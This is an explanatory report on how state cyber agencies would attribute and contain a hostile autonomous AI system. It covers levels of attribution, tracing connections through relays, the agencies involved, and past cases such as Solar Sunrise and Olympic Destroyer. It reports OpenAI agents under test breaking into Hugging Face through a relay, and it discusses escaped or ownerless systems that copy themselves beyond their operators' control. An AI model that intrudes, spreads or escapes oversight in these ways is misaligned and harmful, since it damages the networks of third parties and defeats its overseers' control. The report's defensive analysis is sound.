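# How state cyber agencies would attribute and contain a hostile autonomous AI system

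## The attacker, the agencies and the network

A hostile autonomous AI system carries out harmful operations on computer networks without a person directing each step. It may break into machines, copy data, steal passwords or disable services, and it chooses its next action based on what it has just found. "Hostile" describes the effects and implies no malice in the software. National cyber agencies have decades of practice against human intruders and self-spreading programs. Against an AI system, they would have to attribute the attack, which means judging with a stated confidence which machine, model, operator or state it came from. They would also have to contain the system, which means stopping it from reaching new targets or resources. No agency has published a full plan for this, so analysts have to infer the missing parts from the public record, which consists of past state operations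 against hackers, government guidance, exercises and the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026.

Investigators have to distinguish between the developer, the operator and the host. The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The operator is the person or organisation that set the system running, whether or not they still control it. The host owns the machines on which all or part of the system runs, and may not know it is there, as with a dental practice that has neglected its server. Sometimes one company is all three. In other cases, a developer in one country publishes a model, an operator in another downloads it, and the host is a university in a third.

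### Malware, hackers and agents

Software has spread without supervision for decades. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself to thousands of machines without anyone directing it, and he could not stop it. But it could try only the few ways in that Morris had written into it, and it could no longer spread once administrators closed them. Most malware since then has had the same limit. It does a fixed set of things, defenders learn to recognise them, and a person has to write the next version. An AI system chooses its own steps. When one route fails, it can look for another and write new code for it, so a fix that would stop every copy of a worm may block only one of the AI system's routes.

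Such software is usually called "agentic". The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, uses IBM's definition, a system that can "accomplish a specific goal with limited supervision". Because the definition allows some supervision, it is sometimes hard to distinguish an agent from a human hacker using AI tools. The hacker picks the target, reads the results and decides what to do next, while a model writes the phishing letter or the script. As a rough test, if the intrusion would stall overnight while the person slept, it is the work of a hacker using tools.

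Until recently, most recorded cases involved hackers of this sort. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from a Washington think tank written before the summer of 2026, cites the security company CrowdStrike, which counted 89 percent more attacks by AI-enabled adversaries in 2025 than in 2024. Most of those attackers used existing methods but worked faster. CSIS concluded that defenders who focused on hypothetical AI-discovered flaws risked preparing for the wrong threat. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described much the same pattern, with human adversaries using generative models in their workflows, though at "industrial scale."

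That advice soon became dated. In October, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the security company Symantec had found an agent designed to run a full attack without human intervention, using AI models it hijacked. By November, Google was warning that the era of autonomous attacks had arrived, according to *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (Kidwai, 2026). Neither the agent's design nor Google's warning shows that such attacks have succeeded, or how often, but defenders can no longer treat autonomous attackers as hypothetical.

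In March 2026, analysts proposed the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" (HACCA) for the most capable systems. A HACCA can plan and carry out complex attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight, at the level of a sophisticated criminal group or better. The analysts set the minimum at what ten experienced hackers could do in several months with up to $1 million. The term "hostile autonomous AI system" is broader and also covers short-lived and clumsy systems.

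The same analysts guessed that HACCAs might become feasible between 2028 and 2030. They measured tasks by how long they take a human expert, and looked at the longest tasks that AI models can finish half the time. That length had been doubling about every seven months for software engineering and about every eight for hacking. If those trends continued, models would reach tasks that take a month of human work in late 2028 for software engineering and in spring 2030 for hacking. The analysts called this a suggestive sketch, and it predates the incidents of summer 2026. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes several at OpenAI and Anthropic. In the most prominent, in July, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. That intrusion spread over a weekend, not months, so it does not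 show that HACCAs have arrived. But it makes 2028 look like the safer date to plan for.

### Who, if anyone, is in charge

What an agency ought to do depends heavily on whether somebody controls the system, and on who that is.

A *directed* system has a hostile operator, who sets the goal and leaves the steps to the software. The agent that Symantec found would be one. Most of what agencies have learned from dealing with criminals and foreign intelligence services still applies. They can look for a person, seize servers, bring charges, or put pressure on a government. As with those earlier attackers, the operator will replace whatever the agencies take away, and can start another copy of the system if they switch one off.

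An *escaped* system has a legitimate owner who never intended the attack. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged such a case when it traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own models under test. The owner is an agency's best ally because it holds the logs, knows the model and can turn off the machines. The hard part is finding the owner or getting it to notice, but after that, a phone call may achieve more than any operation.

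An *ownerless* system has nobody in control. Its operator may have lost access to it or gone to prison, or it may have copied itself to machines the operator cannot reach. Agencies would have no one to arrest, deter or contact, so they could only take away the machines and resources it runs on. The published accounts of the 2026 incidents do not describe a case like this. OpenAI, for instance, could still deactivate the unreleased model that had taken part in the intrusion. Everything written about ownerless systems is therefore inference, though some of it is carefully reasoned.

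A system can move from one of these conditions to another, and they may look alike to the victim for days. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it did not yet know which model had attacked it or whose model it was.

Policy papers usually discuss escaped and ownerless systems together, under the heading "loss of control". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, uses the phrase for situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The study found no shared framework for analysing such events and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Without one, it is harder for an agency to decide at short notice whether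 to alert a minister.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) offers a vocabulary that might help to fill it. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 scenarios, and compared them by severity and by how hard the harm would be to interrupt. It calls an event a "deviation" if it causes some harm but stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control means great damage that is difficult but not impossible to contain, and "strict" loss of control means human extinction. Apollo describes the boundaries as approximate, so they would not settle borderline cases. The Hugging Face intrusion was almost certainly a deviation, because it reached a limited set of internal datasets and some credentials. Emergency planning is mostly about bounded events, and the public record is thinnest on these.

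### What such a system needs

Whoever controls it, the system needs a model, hardware, credentials, money and a network connection.

The hostile system can use a copy of the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run. Or it can send requests over the internet to a provider that runs the model on its own machines. This difference matters more than any other on the list because a provider can see the requests and close the account, while a developer cannot shut off a copy of the weights on someone else's machine. The agent in Symantec's report relied on hijacked models, so whoever ran those models could in principle have cut it off.

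The most capable models run on specialised processors, mostly in data centres, and an operator has to buy, rent or steal time on them. Smaller models fit on a good workstation but are less capable. The weights of a large model take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, so moving a copy is slower and easier to notice than moving a worm.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove a user is allowed to access a machine. The system needs them for its own accounts and, usually, to move around inside a victim's network. Their owners can revoke them if they know which ones the intruder has taken. The system also needs money for rented machines, domain names and model access, though it can use stolen accounts instead of paying for much of this. The network connection carries the attack to its target. If the model runs in one place and its tools in another, the connection also links the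 two.

Nearly everything on this list comes from a supplier, generally a private company and often in another country. A government therefore has many places to intervene but directly controls few of them. The analysts who proposed the HACCA label advise defenders to work in four layers: delay the spread of dangerous models by securing their weights, defend likely targets by finding and patching flaws early, detect hostile activity by sharing intelligence, and disrupt active operations by restricting computing power, finance and network access. They call these measures starting points and say none has been validated against a system of this kind.

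### How traffic crosses the internet

Every machine that exchanges traffic over the internet uses an IP address, a number such as 203.0.113.7. A whole office can share one address, and a machine can change its address, so an address identifies a connection at a particular time, not a person. Addresses come in blocks, and each block belongs to a network operator, such as a telephone company, cloud provider or university. Public registries show which operator holds each block, but only the operator can identify which customer was using an address at a given time, and only if it kept the logs.

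A worldwide directory translates domain names, the readable names in web and email addresses, into IP addresses. The holder of a name can point it at a different address within minutes. If compromised machines are set to contact a domain name, an attacker can point that name at a new server and keep controlling them after defenders have shut down the old one.

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and traffic is routed from one network to the next using those announcements. A packet of data carries its source and destination addresses, but no list of the networks it crossed. No central office monitors a packet's whole journey or could stop it.

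Suppose a hostile system runs on a rented machine in one country and attacks a hospital in another. It would probably connect through a relay, a machine that passes traffic along, so that the hospital sees the relay's address and not the source's. OpenAI found that its escaped models had used an account on an outside service in this way. The relay's owner is a host, and quite possibly another victim. There may also be a command server, which gives instructions to infected machines or scattered agents and receives their results.

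Using the hospital's own logs, investigators could trace the attack only as far as the relay. The relay's network operator may hold a more useful flow record, which, like an itemised telephone bill, shows which addresses exchanged traffic, when and how much, but not the content. Encryption hides what the machines sent each other, but the flow record still shows that they communicated.

### Who does what

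Signals-intelligence agencies gather intelligence from communications and other electronic signals, mainly abroad. The United States has the National Security Agency (NSA), Britain has GCHQ, and Australia has the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). These agencies are the most likely to see traffic on foreign networks, and they keep extensive records on other states' hacking groups. All three also help defend domestic networks.

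Civil cyber defence agencies warn potential targets, publish the technical traces of an attack and help victims recover. They do not normally break into an attacker's machines. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects civilian federal networks and advises the companies that run power, water and hospitals. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does similar work but is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency.

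Military cyber forces run operations that disrupt an adversary's systems. They include US Cyber Command and Britain's National Cyber Force, which draws its staff from GCHQ, the armed forces and other parts of government. Police use warrants to act against the same machines. In the United States, the FBI investigates intrusions, collects evidence fit for a court and notifies victims. A private company that finds an intruder may well go to law enforcement first, as Hugging Face did after its intrusion.

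The newest bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), assess what AI models can do and how they might cause harm. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, both have dedicated risk-assessment teams. Neither hunts intruders, but their staff may know better than anyone else in government how a particular model behaves, which could help to identify one. It is uncertain how much CAISI could help in a crisis. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described it in November as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. The same Associated Press story, carried as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), adds that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office.

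That story calls the body CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be CAISI under a new name. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The order kept the existing statutory definition, and agencies still use both terms (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). An American document about "SI" may therefore concern ordinary AI. The administration has also set up a Super Intelligence Task Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

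China divides the same work among the Ministry of State Security, the Ministry of Public Security, the Cyberspace Administration and the army's Cyberspace Force. In Japan, the National Cybersecurity Office in the Cabinet Secretariat coordinates the work, and the police and the Self-Defense Forces carry out operations.

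## What it means to attribute an attack by an AI system

Attributing an attack can mean tracing it to a machine, a model, an operator or a state, so an agency's announcement conveys little unless it specifies which of these it means and how sure it is. The same intrusion may have come from a server in Rotterdam and from Russia, but even good evidence identifying the server does little to show that Russia was responsible. *Untangling attribution* (Clark and Landau, 2010), a paper for a US workshop on deterring cyberattacks, argued that the attribution problem is really several problems.

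Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, uses an invented case to show that an attack can be attributed in several ways. An intruder breaks into a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco through a hijacked computer in Arkansas, whose owner is not involved. The intruder is a Chinese citizen in Greece who belongs to a Russian crime group. The group's leader recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence, who complained about the San Francisco facility. An investigator could attribute the intrusion to the Arkansas computer, the intruder, the crime group, Greece, China or Russia. Lin, a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, sorts such answers into the machine, the perpetrator and the adversary who is ultimately responsible. Which of these an agency needs to identify depends on what it wants to do next.

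In Lin's account, the perpetrator is usually a person at a keyboard. When an AI system chooses the steps of an attack, no person types them, and the role of perpetrator is divided between the model that produced the actions and the operator who started it. Lin mentioned that the culprit might be a program somebody had set to run on its own, but in 2016 he could treat this as an aside, listed among the reasons people give for pessimism about attribution.

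### Machine, model, operator, state

| Level | Question | Evidence | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Which computers launched or relayed the attack? | Addresses, logs, flow records, the contents of a server | Blocking, isolating or cleaning a machine |
| Model | Which AI model chose the steps, and through which copy or account? | A provider's request logs, files on the machine, the system's habits | Closing an account, getting help from the developer, judging what the system could do next |
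| Operator | Who set it running? | Payments, registrations, slips, informants | Getting it switched off, arrest, a lawsuit |
| State | Which government, if any, ordered it, backed it or let it happen? | Intercepted orders, history, motive, political judgement | Protest, sanctions, retaliation |

Defenders can act on a machine-level finding almost at once. Clark and Landau describe a flooding attack, in which thousands of hijacked computers overwhelm a website with traffic. Defenders can blunt it with only some of the attacking machines' addresses. If they block an innocent machine for a few minutes, its owner will probably blame the website. An FBI agent told Clark and Landau that in attribution "you're not looking for a computer; you're looking for a person." Punishing the organiser takes longer and requires different evidence.

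The closest counterpart to the model level in the older literature is the malware family, a set of programs with shared code. Researchers linked the spying program Duqu to the makers of Stuxnet, which had sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, because the two shared parts that few people could have obtained. Widely used code is much weaker evidence. The same should hold for models. Identifying an unreleased model that exists only inside one company, as in the Hugging Face intrusion, nearly ends the search for an operator, while identifying a model that anybody can download barely narrows it.

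Evidence alone cannot settle whether a state is responsible for an attack. Lin uses a scale of government involvement from the researcher Jason Healey. At the lowest level, a government cannot detect the hackers on its territory. At successively higher levels, it bans them but cannot enforce the ban, tolerates them, encourages them, directs them, and finally does the hacking itself. Forensic evidence may help to place a government on this scale, but the level at which others hold it responsible is a political choice. ORF America, a think tank, likewise attributes most of today's uncertainty to the link between perpetrators and the government they work for, and less to the technology.

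A finding at one level can at most give a lead at the next. Karen's computer can lead investigators to Greece only if it still holds traces of George's computer, and a keyboard set to Chinese suggests a Chinese speaker but doesn't identify the person.

### From clues to a judgement

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) describe how investigators attribute attacks in practice. They argue that analysts reduce their uncertainty by degrees, rather than facing a problem that is either solved or unsolvable. Analysts do this on three layers, which the paper calls the Q Model. On the technical layer, they ask how the intruder got in and moved around. On the operational layer, they ask how much preparation the operation took, whether it belongs to a longer campaign, and what was happening politically at the time. On the strategic layer, senior people ask who was behind it and why,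 and they are supposed to challenge the draft answer before accepting it. Work can start on any layer. For example, a tip from a spy may prompt engineers to look for an intrusion they had missed.

Attribution tends to become less certain as analysts move from how an intruder entered a machine, which an engineer can check, to the motive, which is a hypothesis. Rid and Buchanan recommend widening the range of sources brought to a case, which intelligence officers call the aperture. Their best example is Moonlight Maze, a long series of thefts from US military and research networks that came to light in 1998. Investigators began with the digital traces, then added intercepted communications and human sources. They also searched old overhead images of suspected buildings for recently installed communications equipment. They could attribute the thefts to the Russian government with reasonable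 certainty only after gathering this wider evidence.

Many of the clues in the paper come from human habits and mistakes. In 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese officers whose servers went quiet at lunchtime, at night and at weekends, Shanghai time. One spying program contained Spanish slang. A leader of the hacker collective Anonymous forgot to switch on the software that hid his internet address. The security company CrowdStrike traced a hacker's nickname to a real name and then to a photo album, whose pictures led it to a Chinese army building in Shanghai. Rid and Buchanan think identifying individuals is valuable because individuals link the technical traces to an organisation.

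Attribution techniques that rely on human traces, such as work patterns and personal photos, would probably be much less effective when a model carries out the attack, although nobody has published a test of that. The operator is still human and has to rent machines, pay for them and write instructions. Investigators would have fewer human slips to find, and would have to look for them at the start of the operation and in its accounts.

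Analysts then have to say how confident they are. The US intelligence guidelines that Lin quotes define three levels. High confidence generally means that the information is of high quality or that the question allows a solid judgement, though that judgement can still be wrong. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but not good enough or corroborated enough for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is questionable, too fragmentary for solid inference, or from sources that analysts have concerns about.

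These levels describe the strength of the evidence, not the likelihood of the claim. In an estimate of Iran's nuclear programme, US analysts judged "with low confidence" that Iran had "probably" imported some weapons-usable material. They thought this was likely, but their evidence was thin. A minister who hears only "low confidence" may wrongly conclude that the analysts thought it unlikely.

An attribution made with high confidence can still leave another explanation possible. When the security company Mandiant linked a group of hackers to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army in 2013, it conceded that a secret, well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers might instead have run a years-long spying campaign right outside the unit's gates. Mandiant plainly thought this absurd, but stating it showed readers what they would have to believe to reject the finding.

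To make such judgements more uniform, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, issued *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* in 2018. ODNI's *Cyber Threat Framework* page describes the guide as a collection of best practices with "a simple rubric" for describing attribution when information is incomplete or contradictory. Shared terms make it harder for one agency to mistake another's hunch for a finding, though they cannot fill gaps in the evidence.

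Speed is the remaining difficulty. Rid and Buchanan expect the quality of attribution to fall when analysts have less time, and Lin writes that "what is hard is prompt high-confidence attribution." High-confidence attribution may take weeks or months, and an autonomous system could do a great deal of damage in that time, so an agency may have to act on the levels of attribution it has already established.

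### Two wrong turns

In February 1998, intruders broke into US military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. Senior officials feared that Iraq was attacking the networks that American forces would need in a war. The investigation, codenamed Solar Sunrise, led within weeks to two teenagers in California and an eighteen-year-old in Israel who had coached them.

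The machine-level finding was sound, because traffic had passed through the Gulf. Officials went wrong when they inferred that a state was responsible, partly because the political context made Iraq the obvious suspect. Rid and Buchanan rightly count geopolitical context as a clue, but it is also the clue most likely to match what officials already fear. Today's equivalent would be an AI system that attacks a power company during a crisis with China. The timing would look like evidence of intent even if the system had escaped from a laboratory in Ohio and had no information about the crisis.

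In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the website and wireless network of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony. Parts of it resembled the tools of North Korean hackers, and other parts pointed towards China. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then found that a hidden piece of data matching a North Korean tool did not fit the program that contained it, because someone had planted it to mislead investigators. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged officers of Russian military intelligence with the attack.

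Rid and Buchanan had warned four years earlier that language traces and working hours are easy to fake. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, observes that false flags may be meant less to fool intelligence services, which have other sources, than to weaken public confidence in attribution and so the political will to respond.

An AI system might also leave misleading clues without anyone intending to deceive. If it uses published attack tools because they work, it could leave the same traces as a group that used them earlier. Analysts would misread these traces if they assumed that every clue was either a mistake or a deliberate deception. They should therefore give shared tools less weight when an AI system may have chosen them, and should not infer that a state was responsible solely from evidence that someone planted a clue.

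### Reaching a judgement and announcing it

An agency can hold a high-confidence judgement and keep it secret. Lin's reasons for doing so are that a public accusation brings demands for evidence that may expose sources, and for retaliation that leaders may think unwise. Governments also have reasons to go public. C4ISRNET's *Why the government will publicly name the hackers who attack the US* (2018) reported that new White House and Pentagon strategies promised more public attribution to deter and embarrass enemies.

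Governments often publish far less about their attributions than analysts would want. In October 2016, two US agencies said the intelligence community was confident that Russia had hacked the Democratic National Committee, but *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* notes that their statement gave no evidence. *Official public political attribution of cyber operations*, a study by the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that only some official attributions mention evidence and that few give a level of confidence or likelihood. The legal scholar Eichensehr (2020) argues that public attributions should include enough evidence for others to cross-check them. Rid and Buchanan also favour openness, partly because outsiders improve the analysis once they can see the details.

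Publishing an attribution can change the attack. When Kaspersky exposed the Spanish-language spying operation in 2014, its operators dismantled it within an hour. After Mandiant's report on Unit 61398, the activity it described stopped for 41 days and then resumed at a lower level. Both reactions required somebody to read the report. The operator of a directed AI system might well react the same way, but a system with no owner might carry on as before.

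When a system has escaped, agencies have another reason to publish early, which did not arise in the older literature. The owner may not know that the system is theirs. If an agency describes the machine and the attacker's behaviour without accusing anyone, a company could recognise its own experiment. The agency can publish this description before it has any view on who the operator is.

### If nobody directed the attack

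A short argument seems to show that attribution fails altogether for an AI system outside anyone's control:

1. To attribute an attack is to identify an agent who is responsible for it.
2. An AI system is not such an agent.
3. Nobody directed the attack.
4. So nobody is responsible, and there is no one to attribute it to.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument in 2007 about robots that kill without human instruction. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, summarise his "responsibility gap": if the machine is not a moral agent and no human can justly answer for what it does, then using it violates a basic requirement of war. But Sparrow concluded that deploying such weapons is unethical, so even on his view the people who deploy them have something to answer for.

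Premise 1 is false as a general definition. An agency that finds the attacking server has attributed the attack to a machine, and can act on that finding whether or not anybody is to blame. The premise fits only judgements about an operator or a state, and even there it conflates two questions that Lin separates, who did it and who is to blame.

Premise 2 is acceptable because no agency could usefully indict or sanction a model, which is a file of numbers. Little in the argument depends on whether some future system might deserve blame. Identifying the model is still worthwhile for the practical reasons in the table.

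The argument has problems in premise 3 and in the step from there to the conclusion. "Nobody directed the attack" may mean that no person chose this target or this step, which is true by definition of the systems at issue. Someone could still have trained the model, set it running, given it tools or failed to watch it. People are responsible for many things they never directed, such as a fire they left burning. Whether the conclusion follows depends on which people it is about.

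The *operator* is the hardest to excuse because it chose the system's goal, permissions and network connection. Losing control afterwards limits what it can do about the attack, but it still started the system. OpenAI never directed its models to break into Hugging Face, yet nobody had difficulty attributing the intrusion to OpenAI once the company had checked its records.

A *developer* that also runs the system is an operator. A developer that only published the weights is less directly connected to the attack. Investigators may establish with high confidence that its model did the damage without reaching a finding on fault. To determine fault, they would need to know what the developer could have foreseen and what the operator changed.

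The *host* is usually not to blame for the attack, but it is the party to contact. Clark and Landau describe the owner of a hijacked intermediate machine as a victim of its security flaw. But if the host learns what is running on the machine and leaves it there, it is then tolerating the attack, which is one of Healey's rungs.

The most dangerous case is a *state* losing control of such a system after building it. In 2025, Dubber and Lazar saw no public evidence that any state had fielded a fully autonomous cyber weapon. But they expected states to want one for threatening power and water supplies, or for retaliating automatically if an enemy destroyed their leadership. They also expected states to field it before testing it properly. If one got loose, investigators might find all the signs of a state operation, including costly preparation and detailed knowledge of the target. They could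 then wrongly conclude that the state ordered the attack, when it had only built the weapon.

Lin's example of a naval incident suggests how to handle a state's claim that it lost control of an AI system. If a warship fires on another country's vessel and its government blames a rogue captain, that government has to prove it, say by opening its message logs, prosecuting the captain or paying for the damage. Lin doubts that the convention carries over neatly to cyberspace, but it works rather well as a practical demand. A state that has truly lost control of a weapon can hand over the design, the logs and any means of shutting it down, and refusing to do so gives others reason to doubt that the attack was an accident. Agencies would do well to judge separately who built the system and who ordered the attack, and to state their confidence in each judgement, since it makes little sense to retaliate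 against a government that also wants the system stopped.

The argument therefore leaves a problem of evidence, but it does not show that attribution is impossible. The operator may be dead or too well hidden, or the attacking system may be a copy that another copy launched, several generations removed from any human decision. In such a case, an agency can truthfully report that it has identified a machine, and perhaps a model, but no operator.

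Some legal scholars would assign new owners to AI systems that have none. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns an AI agent that another agent created unprompted, but Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, thinks ordinary property law can supply an owner. If investigators can trace the system to its creator, the creator owns it. If they cannot, and it sits on a server that one person or firm uses exclusively, it goes with the server. If it runs in a large provider's cloud, it belongs to whoever first gains decrypted access and takes custody. Where custody costs more than it is worth, a government or charity could pay a bounty. Fagan also foresees owners deliberately cutting ties to a system to avoid tax or regulation while still using its services.

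Fagan is mainly concerned with useful software that earns untaxed income, and the rules fit a hostile system less well. The dental practice with the neglected server would become the owner of an attacker it had never heard of. First possession in the cloud could reward a security company, but equally a criminal who wanted the system for himself. The bounty is more promising because it pays for capture without assigning fault. Ownership rules determine who must look after the system from now on, but not who set it running, which police and foreign ministries need to know.

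### One intrusion, three levels of confidence

Suppose something breaks into a hospital group's network, copies patient files and starts locking staff out of their accounts.

The hospital's logs and a cloud company's flow records both show the attack coming from one rented server. The company examines the server and finds agent software running, with a list of commands that matches the damage minute by minute. Analysts attribute the attack to this machine with high confidence. The hospital can then block the address, and the agency can ask the cloud company to isolate the server and preserve its contents. If the server also runs something for an innocent customer, the company has to weigh the disruption to that customer before isolating it.

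The software sends its requests to a reseller that offers several AI models. A settings file specifies one of them, and the style of the commands is consistent with that model. But anyone can edit a settings file, and the reseller has not yet produced its records, so the agency has moderate confidence that it has identified the right model. With that much confidence, it can call the developer, ask it to search its logs and suspend any matching account, and warn other hospitals about what this model tends to try next. It needs stronger evidence before telling the press that the developer's product attacked a hospital.

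The agency has low confidence about who the operator is. Somebody paid for the server with a stolen card, and the account's recovery email resembles the nickname of a freelance programmer abroad who once asked in a forum about the hospital's software. The agency may open a file on the programmer and quietly ask the other country's police what they know. It has no grounds for sanctions or a public accusation, and a prosecutor would need far more evidence, since a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The agency has no finding about whether a state was involved, and the programmer's nationality is not enough to make one.

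Lin's rule that graver actions require more confidence covers most of these choices, but it is harder to apply to calling the programmer, because the call's effect depends on whether he intended the attack. If he is the operator and has lost control of an experiment, he may be able to end the attack in five minutes, and if he turns out not to be the operator, the agency need only apologize. But if he launched the attack deliberately, the call warns him, and he may start another copy on a server that nobody has found.

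## How agencies trace a connection to its source

Investigators trace a connection backwards from the victim. The victim's records show which machine the traffic last came from, and that machine's records may show the one before it. Investigators continue until they reach a machine that issues the commands instead of passing them on. At each step they need records from another machine, usually with a different owner, and the trace stops if they cannot get them.

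内閣官房国家サイバー統括室's *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025), a slide deck from Japan's National Cybersecurity Office, describes attackers who put several hijacked machines between themselves and a target. Even when the victim sees a Japanese address, following the chain usually leads to a hijacked machine abroad. The deck reports that 99.4 percent of the attack-related traffic Japanese police observed in 2024 came from foreign addresses. That figure covers only the last machine in each chain, so an attacker using a foreign relay could still be in Japan.

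### From one record to the next

Investigators start with the victim's own logs, which the victim can simply hand over and which should show the address that connected, the time and the account it used. Many firms overwrite their logs after a few weeks or months, while a 2021 White House memorandum told US federal agencies to keep most logs searchable for 12 months and archived for 18 more. An intruder can also delete logs on any machine it controls, so copies stored elsewhere are valuable. Japan's government adopted an emergency package in November 2026 that includes a police team to preserve logs and other early evidence, according to 小島 (2026), in *高市首相、能動的サイバー防御の法改正を指示 民間企業への不審な通信も政府が監視・分析へ？*.

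Many carriers put hundreds of customers behind one address and tell them apart by the time and the port, a number that separates one connection from another. The packet doesn't include its time of arrival, so the receiving machine adds it from its own clock. If the hospital's clock is four minutes slow, or its log leaves out the port, the carrier may name the wrong household.

The relay's network operator can look up which customer had the address at that time. American investigators can usually get a subscriber's name with a subpoena, but need a court order for more detailed records and a warrant for content. US law does not generally require internet providers to keep connection logs. Britain can order a provider to keep them for up to 12 months. Australia requires providers to keep customer and connection data for two years, but exempts the internet addresses a customer visited. An Australian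 provider could therefore probably name the customer who held an address a year earlier, but might have no record of what that customer's machine had connected to.

Investigators then need to know who was connecting to the relay. If the relay is a rented server, the hosting company can copy its disk, which may hold login records and the address of the next machine. A hijacked home router is less helpful because it has little storage and often loses its logs when restarted. Its owner can agree to let investigators monitor it, or a court can order the carrier to record its future connections. Either method works only while the attacker is still using the router.

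When the relay has kept no records, investigators turn to the flow records of the network around it. Operators collect these to plan capacity, settle bills and spot floods of traffic, and keep them for days to several months. Police usually need a court order to get them. Analysts match connections in these records by timing and size. If a burst of 40 kilobytes reaches the relay and a burst of similar size leaves for the hospital a fraction of a second later, that might be chance, but several hundred such pairs are hard to explain unless the relay is passing traffic along.

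Large operators often log only a sample of packets, which makes tracing less reliable. If an operator logs one packet in every thousand, a short exchange of 200 packets has only about an 18 percent chance of appearing in the logs (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18). A theft of one gigabyte takes roughly 700,000 packets, so about 700 of them would appear. But the stolen files may go to a different machine from the one controlling the attack, and the short exchanges are the ones that lead back to the controller. By the same arithmetic, an AI agent that sent thousands of commands through a relay overnight should be easier to catch than a person who logged in for ten minutes. Nobody has published a test of this, and investigators would lose the advantage if the agent ran on the relay itself.

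Hops abroad take longer to trace. The formal procedure is mutual legal assistance, in which one country's authorities ask another's to obtain the record under the second country's law. A US presidential review group reported in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. About 80 countries belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which provides round-the-clock contact points and lets one member ask another to preserve data for at least 60 days. This prevents deletion, but the requesting country still has to wait for a copy. An EU regulation that applies from August 2026 lets a member state order a provider elsewhere in the Union to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. Outside such arrangements, much depends on whether police in the other country respond.

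Investigators also have to recognise when they have reached the source. On a relay, each outgoing command follows a matching incoming one, so a machine that sends commands without receiving matching ones is probably their source. But an AI agent may send requests to a model hosted elsewhere and act on the replies, in which case its decisions arrive over a connection that the agent opened. An investigator who looked only for incoming connections would stop at the agent's machine and miss the one running the model. Tracing the connection further depends on the records of AI and cloud companies.

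### What a signals agency may already hold

A signals agency can skip some of these requests if it copied the traffic before anyone knew it was important. The Japanese slides list laws in Britain, the United States, Germany and Australia that allow the state to use foreign-related communications data under independent supervision. According to documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, GCHQ had a system that stored the contents of cable traffic for three days and the metadata for thirty. An analyst can search such a store for a relay's address and see what else connected to it, without getting a foreign court order or alerting the host. This works only if the traffic crossed a cable the agency was monitoring and the analyst searches before the data is deleted.

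Agencies and security companies also keep records of which addresses a domain name pointed to in the past, so an old server stays on record after the attacker moves the name to a new one. Registration dates and security certificates can link several names to one buyer. These records work well against groups with habits, such as always renting from the same company, but a system that started last week may have no history to search.

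Agencies can trace a connection fastest if they are already inside the adversary's network. In January 2018 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* and the television programme *Nieuwsuur* reported that in mid-2014 the AIVD, a Dutch intelligence service, had broken into computers used by the Russian hacking group Cozy Bear. Courthouse News reports that the surveillance lasted at least a year, and DutchNews.nl's *Dutch security service hackers monitored Russian interference in US* (2018) puts it at between one and two and a half years. The Dutch had also taken over a security camera. According to the passage quoted in Graham Cluley's *How Dutch intelligence spied on the Russian hackers attacking the DNC*, the group worked in a university building near Red Square, usually about ten people at a time. The AIVD photographed every visitor and compared the pictures with known Russian spies.

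The Dutch did not have to trace the connection through a chain of relays because they already had access to its source. In November 2014 they warned American officials that Cozy Bear had obtained passwords and email from State Department staff, and Boing Boing (2018) reports that US agencies shut down the attack within 24 hours. Despite the Dutch access, Cozy Bear entered the Democratic Party's computers in July 2015, according to DutchNews.nl. The story rests on six anonymous American and Dutch sources. The Dutch interior minister declined to comment on it but praised the country's security services.

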